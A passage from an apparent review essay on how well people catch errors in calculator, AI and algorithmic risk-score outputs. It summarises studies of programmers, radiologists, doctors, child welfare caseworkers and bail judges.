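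LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they saw the wrong answer and then either entered the right one or retyped the calculation. This measure is lenient because it includes students who retyped the calculation and then accepted the wrong answer. Fewer than 2% of students with a working calculator retyped either problem, so retyping was a good sign of doubt.

| Study | Error added | Suspicious of the age | Suspicious of the tuition figure |
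|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20 of 94 users (21%) | 8 of 109 users (7%) |
| 2 | 120% | 53 of 87 (61%) | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| 3, with prizes | 120% | 53 of 96 (55%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |

The paper prints different percentages for the third study, but they do not match its own counts.

In the second study, about four in ten students accepted 114 as the answer to 1,994 minus 1,942. Half of the students saw the problem as a question about a grandmother's age, and the others saw only the bare subtraction. In both studies with the 120% error, the concrete wording made suspicion much more likely. Comparing the studies, LaCour and colleagues found that the larger error raised suspicion only in combination with the concrete wording. It made no detectable difference to students who saw the bare subtraction.

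A structural prior would explain this pattern. People know without subtracting that a woman born in 1942 could not be 114 in 1994, but they would have to estimate the result to notice that 114 is wrong in a bare subtraction problem. The same reasoning would explain why concrete wording had no detectable effect in the first study, since 60 is a normal age for a grandmother. It may also explain why so few students questioned the tuition figure, because many people have no firm idea of what a credit hour should cost. LaCour and colleagues attribute that difference to the division being harder.

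In all three studies, students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious of the calculator, though they were no less likely to use it. In the first study, the researchers made some students wait four seconds for each answer to encourage them to estimate it themselves. The delay had no detectable effect.

In the third study, 12 students from the top 15% of performers would each win a $5 gift card. Students in this study did better on the numeracy test than those in the earlier studies, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator. This is weak evidence on whether prizes make people more suspicious, because the prizes averaged about 50 cents per participant and the studies used different groups of students.

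The second and third studies also included answers that broke a basic rule. The calculator showed −9 × −7 as a negative number, and 42 of 72 users became suspicious in the second study and 29 of 75 in the third. It also showed 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. Only 26 of 99 users became suspicious of this answer in the second study and 36 of 94 in the third. The researchers had expected rule-breaking answers to stand out more than answers that were merely too large, but these answers did not.

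### Experts checking an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) told their participants that the system could be wrong, whereas the students had to notice errors without any warning. The system, also called EduPanel, uses AI to score teaching videos for a particular kind of learner. Twelve experts in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, watched 12 videos and rated each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

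Dong and colleagues had secretly replaced some of the scores with others at least two points away. They kept only the 26 errors that an expert could verify from the video. The experts caught 44% of these, meaning they rated their agreement at 1 or 2. They gave the same low ratings to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

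Larger errors were easier to catch, as the thermometer model in the previous section would predict. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They still missed almost half of the four-point errors, which were the largest the scale allowed.

The experts seldom changed their own rating after noticing an error. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. However, an expert whose rating is already sound does not need to change it when the system's score is wrong. Their reluctance to revise protected the experts from the planted errors, but they also made little use of the correct scores. In a workplace where the system's score stood unless someone changed it, a wrong score would have remained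 if the expert noticed it but said nothing.

One video, on cell division, contained a real mistake about when DNA is copied. EduPanel flagged it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge. Even a careful reviewer needs some expectation to compare an output with before they can find it implausible.

The reference scores came from a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used averages of the experts' own first ratings instead, the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores hardly changed.

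### Errors that look right

Many errors by AI systems are much harder to notice than an implausible age such as 114. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 programmers on real errors made by language models. Each programmer saw short Python functions, each paired with an assertion, which is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. They had to decide whether each assertion was correct.

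Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with language models improved accuracy.

The hardest example concerned a function that lists the items two lists have in common, each once. The incorrect assertion failed if either original list contained an item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Nothing about the incorrect assertion looks strange. To reject it, a programmer has to think of a list with a repeated item and work out what happens, which is verification rather than a plausibility check. This takes longer, with programmers spending an average of 123 seconds when they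 caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they made 50 judgements. They used intuition at least partly in 12 of these, and seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. The numbers are small, and the programmers may have relied on intuition when a problem was hard.

Plain-English explanations did not help either. Those that left out part of what the assertion required made programmers less accurate than exact ones did. Programmers who read the incomplete explanations were also more confident than those who had none.

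### Doctors with wrong advice

Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a system's output despite available evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product, which suggested a standard category for how suspicious each image was. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

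| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got most of these images wrong.

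*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray staff, similarly found that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Experience therefore seems to help clinicians more than it helped the programmers, possibly because a radiologist who has seen thousands of images has a firm expectation of what each category looks like, while a programmer's experience gives her no similar expectation about a logical condition she has never seen.

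Training in the use of AI did not fully protect doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

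Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Reading a wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than these differences suggest, because half of the second group's cases contained no error and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

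### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether people are better at catching wrong outputs once they have found out that a system makes mistakes. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

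For some students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. It still persuaded 61% of these students to switch. Among all the students, including those whose chatbot had a better record, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

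Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, some of which ended with a question that participants had felt sure about. Participants who received feedback followed consistently helpful chatbots 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Participants without feedback followed the helpful ones 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%, and did not work out from the conversations alone that the chatbot was unreliable.

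False claims were harder to defend than true ones only when participants had been very confident of their own answer. This fits the calculator results, since a strong expectation gives people a reason to resist a wrong output.

### A good system and 227 radiologists

A participant who distrusted every output would have caught all the planted errors, but in ordinary use would lose the benefit of a good system. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professional radiologists use genuine predictions from a system more accurate than most of them. The 227 participants judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The system, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. The radiologists received instructions on how it worked and saw 50 examples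 of its output before they began.

Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists X-rays alone, with CheXpert's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert used. The researchers used three designs because each had a different weakness. In design 1, no radiologist judged the same patient both with and without the AI. In design 2, radiologists might have remembered a patient from an earlier session, and in design 3, they always saw the AI's prediction on their second look.

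| Design | Radiologists | What each of them did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Judged 60 patients once, 15 with each combination of information |
| 2 | 33 | Judged 60 patients four times, once with each combination, at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | Judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it |

No definitive test exists for most of the abnormalities, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. The main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. These results held up when the researchers set the reference standard in other ways.

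The clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the reference. A cloudy area may be fluid, pus or blood, and the history helps them judge the cause. For example, a persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely. The history is like Meehl's broken leg but far less decisive, and the gain was correspondingly modest.

Showing radiologists CheXpert's predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, although CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions did influence the radiologists, narrowing the gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's by 18.3%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

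The gains and losses cancelled out on average. CheXpert's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist alone would have been unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, and when the radiologist alone would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Extra information cannot, on average, harm a person who applies Bayes' rule with correct beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the ways in which the radiologists departed from it. They used a version of the rule with two adjustable weights:

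log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule would give the AI's evidence and their own a weight of 1 each. The researchers estimated that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, so they relied far too little on the AI's evidence compared with their own.

As an invented example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then makes a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 8, based on evidence independent of hers. Her odds should rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at only 34%.

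Giving the AI's prediction too little weight would not explain the harm on its own. A radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, so she gains less than she could but does not become worse. In the best-fitting statistical model, radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

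Another invented example shows how this can mislead someone. A hospital has 900 patients, 100 of whom are ill. The radiologist looks for a shadow on each patient's X-ray, and the AI gives each patient a low, medium or high score.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 800 |
| Middling score from the AI | 30 | 80 |
| Shadow visible to the radiologist | 80 | 80 |
| Shadow and a middling score | 24 | 48 |

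A middling score occurs in 30% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so on its own it is evidence of illness, with a likelihood ratio of 3. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a shadow, which puts the chance of illness at 50%. Most ill patients with a shadow get a high score, so a middling score is now evidence against illness. Only 24 of the 72 patients with a shadow and a middling score are ill, so she should lower her estimate to 33%. If she treats the score as independent of the shadow, she will instead raise her estimate, to 75% at full weight or to 57% with the weights from the experiment.

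The radiologists behaved in much this way. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own probabilities on average, although using it correctly would have lowered them. In 22.5% of judgements, treating the prediction as independent would have moved the radiologist's probability in the wrong direction, and access to CheXpert made those judgements worse.

The two weights describe the average radiologist and depend on a statistical estimate of what each one knew before seeing the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis. The finding that uncertain predictions made judgements worse is better supported, because it comes directly from comparing judgements with and without the AI. Results varied considerably between radiologists, and 48% improved with the AI's help.

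The researchers also calculated how a hospital should divide the work. Depending on CheXpert's probability, it could assign a case to CheXpert alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy seldom showed radiologists the prediction. Even when a missed diagnosis was treated as very harmful, the policy involved radiologists in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI. If radiologists combined the information correctly, the best policy would have them use the AI much more often.

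### Trusting bad outputs and discounting good ones

The mammogram readers were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong, while the chest radiologists gave useful predictions only about a quarter of the weight they deserved. Other doctors have made similarly little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the doctors without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

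Giving every reading the same weight can cause both mistakes. In the thermometer example, the resident should rely heavily on a working instrument and hardly at all on a failed one. If she cannot tell whether it is working and always moves halfway towards the reading, she gives good readings too little weight and bad ones too much. Telling her to trust the thermometer more would reduce the first mistake but increase the second. She can reduce both only by getting better at recognising bad readings.

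People often vary how much they rely on a system for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot was more persuasive when participants had been less confident. As a result, confident people are less likely to be talked out of a right answer or corrected when they are wrong, while unsure people are more open to both good and bad advice.

It is less clear whether experts resist good advice more than beginners do. In a study of the oesophagus, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it, and non-experts were more likely to let the AI correct a mistake. By contrast, in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with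 and without a fictitious AI support*, which used invented AI advice about ear infections, doctors with at least 11 years of experience were the least likely to follow wrong advice and also the least likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right.

### Artificial error rates and low stakes

Researchers need many errors to get a result from a small number of people. The mammogram readers received wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images, and the doctors in Pakistan received errors in half of their cases. A hospital would not keep a system that failed so often. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

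As in the thermometer example, a smaller share of rejections is justified when errors are rare. In the EduPanel study, the experts rejected 44% of the 26 wrong scores and 10% of the 80 correct ones, so about 59% of their rejections were justified. At the same rejection rates, only about 19% would be justified for a system that was wrong 5% of the time, and about 4% for one that was wrong 1% of the time.

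This calculation assumes that the experts would behave the same way when errors are rare, but the experiment cannot show this, and they might relax and miss more. Frequent errors can also make participants suspicious of the set-up. By the end of the second calculator study, 47 of the 120 students said they had suspected the calculator, compared with 4 of 120 in the first study, where the errors were smaller and fewer. A high error rate may therefore make people look more alert than they would be at work. Starting with a run of correct suggestions, as in the mammogram experiment, may make them look less alert.

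The planted errors are also unlike real ones. People who use ordinary calculators get wrong answers mainly by pressing the wrong key or choosing the wrong operation, not because the calculator adds 15% to the answer. Dong and colleagues discarded errors that an expert could not have verified from the video, which was fair to their participants but removed the errors that would be hardest to catch in practice. The programmers did see real mistakes by language models, but the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, and the remaining ones may be harder or easier to spot.

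Little depended on the answers, since no patient was waiting for the result and the students took part for course credit. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy and found no significant difference between how the AI affected them and how it affected the others. But a bonus of that size is a poor substitute for the prospect of harming a patient or facing a lawsuit, which could make a doctor more careful or more reluctant to depart from the system's advice.

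Participants in these experiments usually worked alone and for a few hours at most. The officers who rejected the false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 could check data from other sensors and talk to colleagues at other command posts. A doctor can often order another test or wait a day to see how the patient's condition changes. An experiment that removes these options measures how well people judge an output alone, so it may underestimate how many errors people would catch in a hospital or command centre.

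## Overrides of risk scores in child welfare and the courts

Child welfare agencies and courts use risk scores to help decide which families to investigate and which defendants to release. Their records cover thousands of real decisions in which a mistake could harm someone. But researchers seldom know which scores were wrong, and often cannot find out what would have happened if the official had decided differently. A computer fault in Pennsylvania allowed researchers to identify some of the wrong scores.

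### A faulty screening tool in Allegheny County

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A worker listens to the caller, looks up the family in the county's databases, and decides whether to screen the call in, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with this decision. Using the family's welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records, the tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove each child from home and the chance of another call about that child. It converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest one. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" screen-in, although the worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

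Many of the displayed scores were wrong because some database queries returned zero when the true value was higher, which left parts of a family's history out of the calculation. After the county discovered the fault, researchers could compare the score on the worker's screen for each call with the score that the tool would have produced from correct data.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used these pairs of scores to test whether workers followed the tool when it was wrong. The study left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls for which the tool had displayed a score and the worker had a choice.

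Workers screened in 66% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was much larger when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, and about 30% of the others. When the corrected score called for a mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share of calls whatever the screen displayed, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

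The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among the investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to contradict a tool can protect families from its errors. Overriding a system when it is wrong is called a corrective override.

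### Whether the workers noticed the errors

Workers could have produced these results without noticing anything implausible. A worker who could not see the score, and decided every call from the conversation and the records, might screen in 60% of high-risk calls and 30% of moderate-risk ones. A call that displayed 13 but should have displayed 18 would be high-risk, so she would have a 60% chance of screening it in, compared with 30% if 13 were correct. Her decisions would look just like those in Allegheny County.

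The workers paid some attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but among calls whose corrected score qualified them for a mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%. Workers could also form an opinion before they saw the score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average and that the score appeared only after the worker had entered everything about the case. Workers could also look up the family's correct history in the databases.

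The fault lasted until February 2019, about two and a half years after the launch, and according to Cheng and Chouldechova the workers did not know about it. Some workers may have doubted individual scores, but if they had often found scores implausible, somebody would probably have worked out that the tool was missing parts of families' histories.

In 2022 the first research team published a longer analysis under the same main title. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared calls with the same corrected score and adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They found that, of the 10,946 calls after the launch, the displayed score was too low for 53%, too high for 24% and correct for 22%, though most errors were small. The mandatory label was usually missing when it should have appeared but rarely appeared by mistake.

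| Corrected score | Label displayed | Label not displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Called for a mandatory label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Did not call for one | 41 | 8,056 |

The 41 calls in the bottom row are too few for a firm conclusion about mistaken labels. If the 57% in the earlier paper came from about as many calls, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points, more than the difference between 57% and 66%.

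Fogliato and colleagues also found a hint of automation bias in these calls. A mistaken label appeared to raise the odds of a call being screened in to about 2.4 times those of a similar call with a correct score, although the result did not meet their threshold for statistical significance. Workers may therefore have resisted mistaken labels more than correct ones but still followed them too often. Screening out a labelled call also took more effort, because the worker had to persuade a supervisor. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a comparable effect among bail judges. When the algorithm recommended leniency, lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30% to 40%, perhaps because a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision.

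The evidence about scores that were too low is much stronger, but it also counts against the idea that workers spotted errors. Calls with these scores had 1.7 times the odds of being screened in as correctly scored calls with the same corrected score. Once investigated, they also had 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. The families were therefore in greater need than even the corrected score indicated. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts scores most for families with long histories, and workers could see those histories. Their access to this information explains the pattern better than the idea that they found a score of 12 unbelievable.

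The corrected score is a prediction from past records and leaves out what the caller has just said, so a worker who departs from it may be right. Whether a family receives services is a better test than the score, but the county only knows this for families it investigated. Workers screened out about 40% of the calls in the 11 to 15 range whose scores were too low, and nobody visited those families to find out whether they needed help. Investigators can also read the same records as hotline workers, so the two groups' judgments are not fully independent when they agree.

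De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that experience might explain the results, because many of the workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing senior workers, who had handled at least 300 calls before the launch and 300 after it, with junior workers, who started later. Senior workers screened in far more calls, and junior workers' decisions followed the scores more closely. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated for wrong scores.

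Overrides can affect racial disparities as well as accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated the calls with the highest displayed scores, it would have screened in 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of the others. The workers actually screened in 62% and 53%. They treated the scores the same way for both groups, so the smaller gap came from the other information they considered.

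### Which scores caseworkers question

The Allegheny records contain decisions but not the reasons for them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied caseworkers' reasons in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. In a randomised trial, some teams could see a new risk score, also from 1 to 20. The county let researchers record the meetings, and the transcripts cover 207 reports. Teams that could see the score looked at it last, after reviewing and discussing the family's history and the new report.

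Caseworkers sometimes guessed the score before they looked it up. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and the score was 15. After hearing that the family had little history, the caseworker decided to "stick with 8". This is a clear example of a plausibility check, because the caseworker had stated an expectation before seeing the score.

How they reacted depended on the score:

- If the score agreed with their decision, they accepted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed.
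- If it fell in the middle of the scale, they ignored it. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number".
- If it contradicted their decision, they usually looked for reasons why the tool was wrong and kept their decision.

They gave three main reasons for rejecting a score: the tool gave too much weight to the past, it gave too much weight to particular risk factors such as a parent's drinking, and it lacked information about the circumstances. Some of these objections were well founded. The tool did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that the alleged abuser was a new step-parent. In one case the team kept its decision to screen out a report despite a score of 19, because the county had already investigated the concerns behind it.

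Other explanations rested on mistaken beliefs about the tool. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, and one thought a family's score was low because its only recorded problem was a single drink-driving charge. The tool did not use parents' criminal records. Few caseworkers knew how it worked, although all had attended three hours of training. They could still have been right about the family, but these explanations were not evidence that the score was wrong.

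The check most like Petrov's concerned families in which a child had died. Two teams independently insisted that such a family must have a high score, and one caseworker said that if it didn't, there was a problem with the tool. Because this check relies only on how any sensible score must behave, even someone who knew nothing about how the tool worked could use it to detect that the tool was broken.

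A high score changed only two decisions. In one, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse for lack of information, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a caseworker to alert colleagues who were already investigating the family. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

A tool with so little influence can do little good or harm. The way these teams used it, nobody questioned a wrong score or a wrong decision when the two agreed. The transcripts come from the tool's first months in one county. They show how people argue with a score, but not how often those people are right, because they don't include what later happened to the children.

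### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

A study of bail judges provides much less encouraging evidence about overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release arrested defendants before trial, and by law they could consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. Each judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

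Evaluating these decisions is difficult because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside. Researchers can see what happens when a judge releases somebody against the recommendation, but not what somebody she detained against it would have done if released. They also cannot simply compare misconduct rates between judges, since a judge may have a lower rate merely because she releases fewer people.

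Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The measure is

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, but wants to release more people, gets a result of zero. The result is positive if she chose worse than the algorithm and negative if she chose better.

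The second misconduct rate includes some defendants whom the judge detained, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so every judge faced a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80% and has a misconduct rate of 12%, another releases 90% and has a rate of 13%, and a third releases 95% and has a rate of 13.5%. These invented figures lie on a straight line that reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, so 14% is the estimated misconduct rate if the court released everyone below that score. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of risk scores to cover every judge's release rate.

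Angelova and colleagues used random assignment to estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. Without random assignment, they could only have assumed the best or worst about every detained defendant, and the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

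On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimated rate for all defendants, including those they detained, was 14.7%. The judges had on average released a slightly riskier group than random selection would have produced. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than random selection, but this figure has a margin of error of almost 28 percentage points and is much less certain than the estimate that 90% did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues also report the 90% figure, and that the other 10% beat the algorithm, in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

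The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge in that group could have made many good overrides and even more bad ones. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as reasons for letting judges override an algorithm. If a judge overrode the algorithm twice a year for these reasons and was right both times, her average would hardly change.

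The researchers also checked whether the judges were pursuing other aims. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent crimes, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. Comparing judges at their own release rates does not show how many people a court should release. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of the first randomised trial of another pretrial tool, suggests that the tool's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. A judge could be right to release more people than an algorithm recommends and still be poor at choosing which people to release.

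### What the better judges did differently

Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify which ones were in the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues instead put judges in a weaker group if they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and in a stronger group otherwise. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the ranking was not just luck.

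The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores, and they used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but no other characteristic predicted which group a judge was in.

The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The report also included details such as the defendant's address and whether a court officer thought the defendant was a threat to anybody. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger ones to release people who lived in another state or had no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom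 the officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, and both of these did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they paid more attention to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

Inconsistency raised the misconduct rate under the weaker judges more than these habits did. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the information in the reports, then estimated how the judges would have done if they had always followed their usual pattern. The misconduct rate under the weaker judges was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's. Their usual pattern accounted for only about 1 point of this, and departures from it in particular cases accounted for the rest. The stronger judges did better than they would have by always following their usual pattern, which suggests that their departures reflected something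 real about the defendant.

In one natural test, the weaker judges reduced their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The stronger judges did not measurably change theirs. Such crimes are rare, and usually a different judge had released the person, so the case gave them almost no information about the next defendant. The weaker judges appear to have temporarily judged risk by a single vivid case instead of the base rate.

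*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the evidence about the better judges suggestive, since the study had only 62 judges to divide into groups. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger.

### Overrides of offender risk tools

Prison and probation services use similar tools to classify offenders by their risk of committing another crime, and many let the assessor change the result. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) combined 21 studies of this practice, covering eight tools for adults and young people. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). Researchers pair each offender who committed another crime with each one who did not, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the reoffender had the higher risk rating, with ties counting as half. A perfect tool scores 1,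 and random guessing scores 0.5.

In the studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the AUC was .674 before the override and .593 afterwards. This means the original ratings put about 67 of every 100 pairs in the right order, compared with about 59 for the assessors' ratings. The tool ranked these offenders better than the assessors did, even though the assessors had presumably picked them because they thought its ratings were wrong.

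This is good evidence that overrides made the ranking worse, but an AUC within the overridden group cannot show whether assessors were right to move the group as a whole. Suppose an assessor takes 50 offenders rated low-risk and 50 rated medium-risk, and moves them all to high. If 20 of the first group and 30 of the second commit another crime, the original ratings have an AUC of 0.60. The new ratings are all the same, so their AUC is 0.50. But half of the offenders committed another crime, so the assessor may well have been right that "low" and "medium" were misleading labels. Overrides can also change the outcome. If closer supervision keeps an offender moved to high risk from committing another crime, the override will look like a mistake.

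### Why the results differ

The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. They compared people with a tool that had faulty data in Allegheny County, and with a tool that was working as intended in the bail court. Nobody tested whether the hotline workers could beat the corrected score, and they might have done no better than the judges. Allegheny's scoring errors were also mostly small. Among the calls that should have had a mandatory label, only about 10% had a score more than five points from the correct one, so the county's experience is weak evidence about how people handle gross failures.

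The direction of an error also seems to matter. Allegheny's workers compensated for scores that were too low. When scores were too high, they treated the calls differently from others with similar displayed scores only at the top of the scale. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing arithmetic errors. When an error made the recommendation for a violent offence too lenient, the judges gave more lenient sentences, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh. Officials may correct mainly the errors that would lead to the result they most want to avoid, such as leaving a child in danger or punishing somebody too severely.

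The hotline workers also had much better information than the judges. They could talk to the caller, look up the correct values of the tool's inputs, and spend half an hour on the case. The judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They had a few facts that the algorithm did not use, but little chance to check or add to them.

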